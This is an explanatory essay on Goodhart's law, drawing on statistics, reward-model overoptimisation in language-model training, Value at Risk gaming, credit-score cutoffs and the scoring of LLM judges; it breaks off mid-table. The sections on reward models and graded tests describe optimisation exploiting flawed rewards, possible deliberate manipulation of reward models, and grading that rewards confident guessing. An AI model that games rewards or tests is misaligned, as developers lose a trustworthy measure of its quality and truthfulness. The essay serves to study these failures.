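A better result can come with a larger gap between estimate and truth. Suppose that true values and noise both have a standard deviation of 1. Among ten options, the one with the highest estimate has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 1,000 options, these become 4.58 and 2.29, so the disappointment and the true value of the chosen option both roughly double.

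Whether this continues under stronger selection depends on how often very large errors occur. A normal distribution has a light upper tail, meaning that the probability of large values falls so quickly that values many standard deviations above the mean almost never occur. A power-law distribution has a heavy upper tail, where the probability falls slowly enough that enormous values occasionally occur.

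If the goal and the error are independent and normal, a very high score most likely comes from both being fairly high, so stricter selection keeps raising the goal's average value. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not, an extreme score most likely comes from one very large error, and we can infer little about the goal from it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through several combinations of goal and error distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In one, the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, which is on the border between light and heavy tails. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal of the selected options rises and then levels off. With an average error of 0.1, the average goal stays at 0.90 once the cutoff passes 1.

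If the error follows a power law, the average goal rises and then falls back. The next table uses one of their error distributions, with a smallest possible error of 0.01 and an average error of about 0.017:

| Cutoff on the score | Share of options that pass | Average goal of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 0.7% | 0.98 |
| 2 | About 4 in a million | 0.64 |
| 10 | About 4 in 100 million | 0.52 |

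The score is almost perfect for choosing the top 1% of options but nearly worthless for choosing the top one in 100 million. To pass a cutoff of 10, an option needs an error of at least 9, and an error that large is almost as likely for options with low goal values as for those with high ones. An ordinary test of the score on a few thousand options would probably not include any errors of that size.

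Other independent errors follow the same pattern. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, stricter selection raises the average goal towards its maximum, or without limit if it has no maximum. If the error's tail is heavy and the goal's is light enough by comparison, stricter selection eventually returns the average goal to what it would be without selection. A heavy-tailed error does no harm if the goal's tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and very high goals are more common than very large errors, the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest scores.

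An independent error can remove all the benefit of selection, but it cannot make the result worse on average than a random pick. Among options with the same error, only those whose goal value is above some level pass the cutoff, so their average goal value is at least the overall average. This is true for every size of error, so it is also true for all the selected options together.

### When errors depend on quality

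Independence is a strong assumption. People usually adopt a proxy because it worked in familiar cases, and it may fail in unfamiliar ones for reasons connected to the goal. For example, deception can raise an answer's score while making the answer worse.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. Suppose first that they are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high cutoff t, the average goal is then about t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the goal varies more than the error, this is always positive, so stricter selection still helps. Otherwise it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average goal falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. Light tails alone therefore don't make selection safe, although checking the correlation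 between score and goal would show that this score is bad.

Their other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is small. As the cutoff rises, the average goal falls to 0, its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the goal has no lower limit and the average falls indefinitely. There, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, and only its tail grows heavier as the goal gets worse. An uncertainty tag giving the error's mean and variance would be the same for good and terrible options.

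Making some errors smaller can reduce the benefit of selection. Suppose that goals have a standard deviation of 1 and independent normal errors have a standard deviation of 2. An option with a score of 10 has an expected goal of 2. Now suppose that every option whose goal is above 1 or below −1 is measured without error. A score of 10 could then come from an option whose goal is 10, which practically never occurs, or from an ordinary option with a large error. The expected goal falls to about 0.56, and it never gets above 1 as selection becomes stricter. In the original case, positive errors also raised the scores of some excellent options, so mediocre options with large errors were not the only ones to score highly.

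El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user comes to prefer what it has already shown. The proxy understates how strongly past content shapes the user's preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy correlated with the goal at 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score any version achieved was 56,539. They regard this as a suggestive example, not evidence about real recommendation systems.

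It is hard to know which of these cases applies in practice. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can work out the tail of the error in advance for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that a harmful outcome is a plausible default under strong optimisation, and that developers should limit how far they optimise such systems. But Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and the theorems do not show how common the harmful ones are. Not knowing the tail is a reason for caution, but does not make the harmful case the likely one. Developers who have a more trusted measure can also look for the turning point by experiment, checking a sample of outputs against that measure.

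### A rare bad answer with a high reward

Gans gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A language model can give three answers to a question, and a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scores them. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to favour in the training data.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
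| Acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Answer 3 is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. Because this answer is rare, the reward looks good in a test on typical answers. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly and is positively correlated with acceptability across all the model's answers.

Developers often use such rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers with higher rewards while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. Gans represents the result by multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans calculates the two ends of the range, and the same formula gives the values in between:

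| λ | Probability of answer 3 | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Training helps at first because it moves probability from answer 2 to answer 1. Once answer 2 has almost no probability left, training can raise the reward only by moving probability from answer 1 to answer 3. The average reward rises in every row of the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

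Selection without training has the same effect. If software draws five answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average acceptability is 0.84. If it draws 100, answer 3 appears in 87% of cases, the software keeps it whenever it appears, and the average falls to 0.47. The scores contain no random noise, so scoring answer 3 repeatedly would give the same reward each time and would not reveal the problem.

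### Measuring the turning point

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Buying enough preference judgements from people would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 preference labels. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies. They could check the gold score throughout.

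The labels recorded which answer the gold model preferred but not how strongly, so the proxies' predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. The researchers had to rescale them afterwards using labels that kept the gold model's confidence. They had also tried drawing labels at random according to that confidence, but the results were noisier.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score trains the language model. To measure how far either method had moved the model's answers from the original distribution, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

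- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Both curves start at zero, the original model's average score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, with α describing the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

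Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The researchers also compared language models, though of only two sizes. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. They also tried penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. This worked much like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

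The downturn rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise. If it were, the shrinkage formula would apply, and the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of every increase in the proxy score. It could rise less than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy scores them less accurately. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra length had stopped helping.

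The gold standard was a model, so the experiment measured only how the proxies departed from that model. It did not measure any difference between human judges' labels and what people want, which would add to the problem in practice. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

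## What happens when people and institutions respond to the number?

Traders and lenders can study the numbers they are held to and plan around them, unlike the language models in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In banking and mortgage lending, institutions reduced a model's output to one number and attached rules to it, and people then changed what they did.

### Value at Risk

A bank that trades shares and bonds uses a statistical model to estimate a distribution of its possible gains and losses over the next day or two weeks. Value at Risk, or VaR, is one quantile of that distribution. At the 99% level, it is the loss that the model estimates the bank will exceed only 1% of the time. From 1998 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts standards that national authorities write into law, let large banks use VaR to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses.

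Suppose a position has a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is 900, because the position loses 1,000 in nine-tenths of those cases. If the chance of the loss rises to 1.1%, VaR jumps from 0 to 1,000, while expected shortfall rises only from 900 to 1,000.

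VaR can also make a concentrated bet look safer than a spread of small ones. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, gives an example he credits to Marco Avellaneda. Each of 100 bonds has an independent 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise earns 2. An investor can buy one of each or put everything into a single bond.

| | 100 different bonds | 100 units of one bond |
|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | Loss of 106 | Gain of 200 |
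| 95% expected shortfall | Loss of 152 | Loss of 1,840 |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

A bank can therefore lower its VaR by taking more risk. For example, a bank might hold a position with a 2% chance of losing 100, so its 99% VaR is 100. It buys insurance for more than half of the bad cases and pays for it by accepting a much larger loss in the others. If it now has a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000, its VaR falls to zero, but its average loss rises from 2 to 9. Daníelsson describes how a bank could do something similar with options, which are contracts whose payout depends on whether a price crosses a set level, and notes that the bank would be within its rights.

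### How a trader responds to a VaR limit

A limit on the probability of a loss can worsen a trader's tail even if the trader isn't trying to game it. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out the best strategy for an investor who must keep the probability of ending below some floor within a set level. The investor can insure against any state of the market, but insuring against a crash costs the most. The limit restricts only the probability of a loss, not its size, so avoiding a small loss helps the investor comply as much as avoiding a huge one. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to insure fully against moderate downturns and leave the worst states uninsured, up to the permitted probability.

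The next table applies their formulas to one of their numerical cases. The trader starts with 100 and, without a limit, would borrow to hold 160 in shares. The floor after one year is 90. The last column shows the remedy Basak and Shapiro propose, which replaces the VaR limit with a cap on the present value of losses below the floor.

| | No limit | 1% VaR limit | Expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
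| Chance of ending below 90 | 28% | 1% | 3% |
| Median final wealth | 114 | 102 | 101 |
| Average final wealth in the worst 1% of cases | 40 | 35 | 65 |

The VaR limit makes losses below the floor rare, as intended. But the trader has spent money insuring the moderate cases and has less left in the uninsured ones, so a crash leads to a bigger loss than it would with no limit. The trader also takes more risk when the market has fallen far enough to put the floor in doubt but not out of reach, holding more shares than an unrestricted trader would in the hope of getting back to 90.

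These results assume that prices move smoothly and that the trader can buy insurance against anything. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the trader then moves closer to insuring the whole portfolio, which eases the problem. The size of the effect in real banks is therefore uncertain, but traders still have an incentive to put losses where the limit does not count them.

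### When many banks use the same measure

Daníelsson states his wider argument, about the market as a whole, as a corollary of Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." Most risk models assume that traders don't influence the losses being forecast, which is a reasonable approximation while traders act independently. In a crisis, however, banks with similar models reach their limits together and sell the same assets. These sales lower prices, which raises measured risk and forces further sales.

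Daníelsson offers two episodes in support. After Russia's 1998 financial crisis began, volatility in some assets more than doubled, and many institutions breached their limits and moved to safer holdings at the same time. In the crash of 1987, investors who followed a hedging method called portfolio insurance all tried to sell at once. But he says that regulation played no direct part in 1987, so shared models and similar incentives can be enough to cause a rush. The two episodes make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how much a regulatory limit adds to it, and they are weak support for a corollary that allows no exceptions.

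Daníelsson's measurements of the models are firmer evidence. He compared forecasts from several standard models with market data from the 1990s. If a 99% VaR is accurate, losses should exceed it on 1% of days. For models that assumed normally distributed returns, losses exceeded VaR between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as they should have, depending on the asset and the amount of past data used. It was not uncommon for a VaR figure to double from one day to the next and then revert.

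### The London Whale

When plausible models disagree that much, a bank can lower its VaR by changing the model, without changing its positions. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) describes such a case. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Its trades were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale.

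In January 2012 the portfolio helped push the bank's total VaR above its limit of $125 million for four days, and managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office adopted a new VaR model. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left room for more trading. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 10 May the bank withdrew the model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

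Staff had argued that the old model overstated the risk, which can be a legitimate reason to replace a model. But the new model relied on spreadsheets that people filled in by hand. The bank's own review found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved its measure of volatility. If the error had raised VaR instead, an office already over its limit would have had good reason to look for it.

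JPMorgan had other warnings. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in very bad conditions, which was close to the eventual loss, but a risk manager dismissed its results as garbage. So more detailed information would not have been enough on its own, because the people who received it could ignore whatever did not suit them.

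### From VaR to expected shortfall

In 2016 the Basel Committee replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in its standard for banks that calculate trading capital with their own models. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly when large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. Expected shortfall also prevents the options trick from working, because it averages the losses in the tail, and pushing a loss further out raises that average.

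Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR, however. A supervisor can test VaR by counting the days on which losses exceeded it, but Daníelsson notes that testing expected shortfall takes much more data. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, also cannot be elicited on its own by any scoring function. The revised standard therefore still uses VaR to test banks' models against actual results.

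Expected shortfall is still one number. Suppose one position loses 100 in each of the worst 2.5% of cases, while another has a 0.1% chance of losing 2,500 and otherwise loses nothing. Both have a 97.5% expected shortfall of 100, but a bank with capital of 500 would survive any loss on the first and could fail on the second. Basak and Shapiro acknowledge that controlling the size of losses would ideally mean controlling every moment of the distribution (its mean, variance and so on), and present a limit on the average only as a first step.

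Late in 2026, the new measure had limited legal force. The standard is part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which lets banks use a standardised formula from regulators instead of their own models. Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that UBS and Bank of Montreal, which were already subject to the new rules, had chosen the formula. In May, the US version was a proposal without a deadline, according to Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. Devasabai (2026) reported in *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* that British regulators were reviewing the US and EU proposals before settling their own rules on internal models. The European Commission had still not completed its reforms in early December, when Wilkes (2026) described them in *EC likely to ditch standardised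 rebate in final FRTB reforms*. Risk managers expected the planned changes to increase the use of internal models only slightly, according to Wilkes's *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026). For many trading desks, then, expected shortfall from the bank's own model will not set the capital requirement.

### The credit score of 620

American lenders summarise a borrower's chance of default in a FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850 and is higher for safer borrowers. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of US mortgages, released research in the 1990s that linked about half of defaults to borrowers with scores below 620. The companies added score cutoffs to their guidelines on how closely lenders should examine an application, and 620 became a rule of thumb across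 the industry.

A borrower with a credit score of 619 is practically the same risk as one with 620. If lenders treated the two alike, their loans should default at almost the same rate, with slightly fewer defaults at 620. Any sudden change in the default rate at 620 must come from how people respond to that cutoff. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) examined subprime mortgages that lenders had securitised, or sold on to investors. They concentrated on loans to borrowers who had provided little documentation of their income or assets. About twice as many of these loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often, despite the higher scores.

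Their explanation is that investors bought loans above 620 more readily. A lender who expected to sell a loan soon had less reason to check what the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Suppose 100 people apply at each score. Of these, 20 have insecure jobs and a 20% chance of default, while the other 80 have a 10% chance. A careful lender at 619 turns down the 20, and 10% of its loans default. A careless lender at 620 accepts everyone, and 12% default, which is a fifth more. Consistent with this explanation, Keys and colleagues found the effect only where such "soft" information mattered to a borrower's creditworthiness.

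Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute the cause. In their account, lenders chose to screen more carefully below 620 because examining an applicant costs roughly the same at any score, while the benefit is greater for riskier applicants. Above some score, the extra screening is no longer worth the cost, and lenders took their cutoff from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines. A lender that planned to keep every loan might do the same. If easier resale caused the lax screening instead, the share of loans sold should jump at 620. In Bubb and Kaufman's main sample of loans that met Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's standards, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at that score, but the share sold did not.

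Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis improperly pooled loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors, and that the resale rule at 620 applied only to loans with little documentation. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) uses more complete data, covering loans that banks kept as well as loans they sold. It again finds that securitisation affected the screening of subprime loans with little documentation, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. The missing jump in Bubb and Kaufman's sample is good evidence against resale as a general explanation for the cutoff, but it does not settle what happened in the narrower market that Keys and colleagues studied.

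Both sides agree that lenders screened less above 620. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, that may have been sensible, because preventing the extra defaults would have cost more than it was worth. But if Keys and colleagues are right, investors bore losses that lenders could have prevented.

### When predictions change what they predict

Weaker screening can also make the model behind a score less accurate. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied securitised subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, interest rates on new loans increasingly depended on recorded facts such as the credit score. A default model fitted to the earlier loans underpredicted defaults among later ones, especially for borrowers with low scores or little documentation. Earlier, lenders' own checks had kept out some risky borrowers whom the recorded facts did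 not identify. Once those checks weakened, the same score could describe a riskier group of borrowers.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this kind of feedback in general terms. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes or the population that the model is meant to predict. A model is performatively stable if it is still the best model for the data that its own use produces.

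The trader under a VaR limit and the mortgage lender both respond to a threshold, but the two cases need different remedies. A supervisor who sees the trader's full distribution can spot the 0.9% chance of losing 1,000. At JPMorgan, the distribution came from a faulty model, and the office that used the model benefited from the low figure, so a supervisor would have needed someone independent to check the model. With the mortgages, even complete, honestly reported default probabilities would have been too low, because they described borrowers whom lenders had screened more carefully. Refitting the model on recent loans helps only after some of them have defaulted. After the financial crisis, US law began requiring many firms that securitise loans to keep part of the credit risk, which gives them a reason to care about aspects of loan quality that a score misses. But if Bubb and Kaufman are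 right about the cutoff, the requirement should do little to remove the jump in defaults at 620.

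## What is lost when a language model's answers are scored with a single value?

A cutoff on credit scores affected how carefully lenders checked borrowers. Scores can similarly shape language models, because developers use them to decide which answers to train on and which models to release. Some of these scores come from other language models acting as judges, and others from tests that mark each answer right or wrong.

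### Reading a judge's score

A judge computes a number called a logit for every token it might write next, with higher logits for more likely tokens. To read the judge's distribution, software takes the logits at the point where the score is due and keeps those for the allowed scores, such as "1" to "9". It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Developers need these probabilities to calculate the mean. If they read only the text of a judge that always writes its most likely token, they get the mode without having chosen it.

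Wang and colleagues compared the mean and the mode using GPT-4o, a large commercial model from 2024, and three small open models as judges. They used RewardBench and MT-Bench, two collections of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. A method earned one point for picking that answer, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the other answer. Wang and colleagues also varied how the judge compared the answers and whether it wrote out its reasoning first. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The next table gives the accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each answer separately, without written reasoning.

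| Judge | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Ties explain most of the accuracy gap between the mean and the mode. On a nine-point scale, the mode was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. A tie counts as 50% accuracy, while the mean was 72% accurate on those pairs for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Ties therefore account for 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 points of GPT-4o's four-point gap and 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points of Llama's 7.1-point gap. When the mode differed between the two answers, it was about as accurate as the mean.

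A finer scale helps little when the pipeline keeps the mode. When the researchers extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's mode tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs. But when they rounded the mean to a whole number, the finer scale cut GPT-4o's ties from 16% to 3% and raised its accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%. A pipeline that has to store whole numbers can therefore keep much of the mean's benefit by using a fine scale and rounding.

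The researchers also tried penalising uncertainty. One method subtracts from each mean a measure of how far the score might fall below it, √E[max(mean − score, 0)²]. The earlier answer A, with a 45% chance of the worst score, would drop from 2.65 to 1.54, while answer B would drop only from 3.4 to 3.09. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. The spread therefore added little to what the mean already predicted about which answer people prefer. It could help more where some bad answers do much more harm than others, but these benchmarks count every wrong choice equally.

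The order of two answers can also sway a judge comparing them, so developers often ask twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. Its two written verdicts conflict and produce a tie, but the average probability is 65%, which favours A. In one test with Llama on RewardBench, combining the two distributions before picking a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. Once the distributions were combined, using the mode or the mean made little difference.

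### Written reasoning and the judge's doubts

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. Wang and colleagues found that this narrows the judge's distribution over scores. With scores rescaled to 0–1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. The judge bases its score on the argument it has just written, and it might write a different argument on another run. The probabilities from one run don't include this uncertainty. Running the judge several times and comparing the scores could recover some of it, but takes more computation.

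When judges scored answers and the researchers used the mean, accuracy was higher without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when it scored answers separately without reasoning, though GPT-4o's rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%. Reasoning helped small judges that had to name a winner directly. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt for each way of judging, so better prompts might change the results.

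Other studies have reached mixed conclusions about whether a judge model should reason before it scores. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed better with people when it gave the score before the explanation. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a smaller model, Qwen 3 4B, resisted biases such as answer order better when it reasoned first. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that handle both images and text, found clear gains from reasoning for small models and limited gains for larger ones. The gains were bigger on problems with checkable answers than on open-ended tasks. Reasoning may therefore be worth the extra computation when a judge has to work something out, but less so when it gives an overall impression.

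### Newer judges

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested newer small judges, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and some older ones. The mean again agreed with people better than the mode in most runs. They also tried five scoring scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the highest agreement on a scale of 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues did not test that scale, but their results make it doubtful that any scale is best everywhere.

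Even the mean can leave out information that the judge has computed. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models score 1,600 news summaries. The reported score was the mean, rounded to a whole number. They also recorded the judges' activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, just before each score, and trained simple classifiers to predict experts' ratings from a few dozen features of those activations.

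On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is chance, the classifiers raised agreement on coherence from 0.50 to 0.68 with Gemma and from 0.59 to 0.68 with Qwen. On fluency, they raised it from −0.42 to 0.56 with Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.60 with Qwen. The reported score did better than the classifiers only for Gemma's ratings of factual consistency.

This comparison favours the classifiers, because they learned from 1,280 summaries with expert ratings and the judges did not. The fluency instructions also required summaries to have no formatting problems, but the summaries were entirely in lower case, so the judges may have marked them down for something the experts ignored. Part of the gap could therefore come from different standards, which a short correction to the instructions might fix, rather than from information lost in the score.

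Such tests are harder to run on the strongest commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect their activations and may not have access to their token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial service that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5-mini as candidate judges but did not evaluate them, apparently because the necessary probabilities were unavailable. A developer without these probabilities can ask for a score many times and average the results, which approximates the mean but costs more.

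### Pooling judges before scoring

A pipeline with several judges can average their scores, or it can combine their distributions and then calculate a score. JudgeMoE, built by Liu and colleagues, combines the distributions. For each item, a small trained network weights each judge based on that judge's distribution. The system then takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each score, rescales the results to add up to 1, and reports the mean of the resulting distribution.

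Suppose one judge puts 50% on a score of 1 and 50% on 4, while another puts 10% on 1 and 90% on 4. Their means are 2.5 and 3.7, which average 3.1. With equal weights, the geometric means of their probabilities are √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.22 for a score of 1 and √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67 for a score of 4. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.25 and 0.75, for a pooled mean of 3.25. The evenly split judge has less influence than in a plain average. JudgeMoE also sharpens the pooled distribution, which would raise this mean further. The weakness of multiplying probabilities is that one judge can nearly rule out a score by giving it a probability close to zero.

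Liu and colleagues tested six judges in ten settings, each a dataset paired with a scoring scale. They measured Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a method ranks items in the same order as people do. Pooling the judges with equal weights averaged 0.304, and JudgeMoE averaged 0.383. The best single judge in each setting averaged 0.341, but the confidence interval for JudgeMoE's advantage over it ran from −0.007 to 0.088, so the result is inconclusive. This comparison also favors the single judge, because the researchers used the test results themselves to pick the best of the six, and the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate a judge's performance.

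JudgeMoE was later tested in six more settings, with no change to the method. Across all 16, it beat the best single judge by 0.039 on average and scored higher in 12. The difference was statistically significant, but some settings share data, so the evidence is weaker than 16 separate tests would provide. It remained unclear whether JudgeMoE was better than a simpler method that gave each judge a fixed weight based on its past errors.

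Another experiment varied what the combining network knew about each judge:

| Information from each judge | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Mode only | 0.263 |
| Mean only | 0.310 |
| Mode and mean | 0.367 |
| Mode, mean and other summaries of the distribution | 0.378 |

Most of the gain came from keeping two numbers, the mode and the mean, instead of one. Keeping the full distribution added only 0.011 more, and the researchers could not rule out chance. A team that finds full distributions awkward to store might therefore get most of the benefit by storing just the mode and the mean.

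Pooling cannot remove errors that judges share, and the six judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78. Adding a good judge can make the pool worse. In one setting, COMET, a specialised measure of translation quality, reached a correlation of 0.433 alone, but JudgeMoE reached only 0.162 with COMET in the pool. Liu and colleagues recommend using a separate set of human-rated examples to decide whether to pool judges.

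### Agreement with people is not resistance to optimisation

The answers in RewardBench and MT-Bench are fixed, and nobody wrote them to earn high scores from these judges. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the mean still does better when another model trains on a judge's scores.

The mean also gives an optimiser finer differences to exploit. Suppose that software generates 1,000 answers and 50 of them tie for the highest mode. The software could pick one of the 50 at random, or it could pick the one with the highest mean. That answer's mean may be higher because the answer is better or because the judge overrates one of its features. The results on ties show that differences in the mean are informative for ordinary pairs, but not whether they remain informative among the highest of many thousands of scores.

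Even mild selection among answers can reveal weaknesses in a judge that don't show up in its overall agreement. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested judges on about 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.87 across all the answers but only 0.70 among answers to the same prompt. A judge can raise the first figure partly by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to one prompt. GPT-4.1-mini produced ties 58% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. Rescaling a judge's scores to make them better calibrated does not solve this problem, because if the new scores keep the old order, the same answer wins, except where there was already a tie.

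### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Scores on tests with known answers do not depend on a judge's opinion of quality, but they can also hide uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests encourage models to state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

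Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues show that this holds whatever a test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept.

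Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 64 on average. A developer who selects models by this score will choose the one that gives about 36 wrong answers over the one that gives none.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the test's instructions. The expected score for answering is then

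p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is above t, so a model should answer if its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
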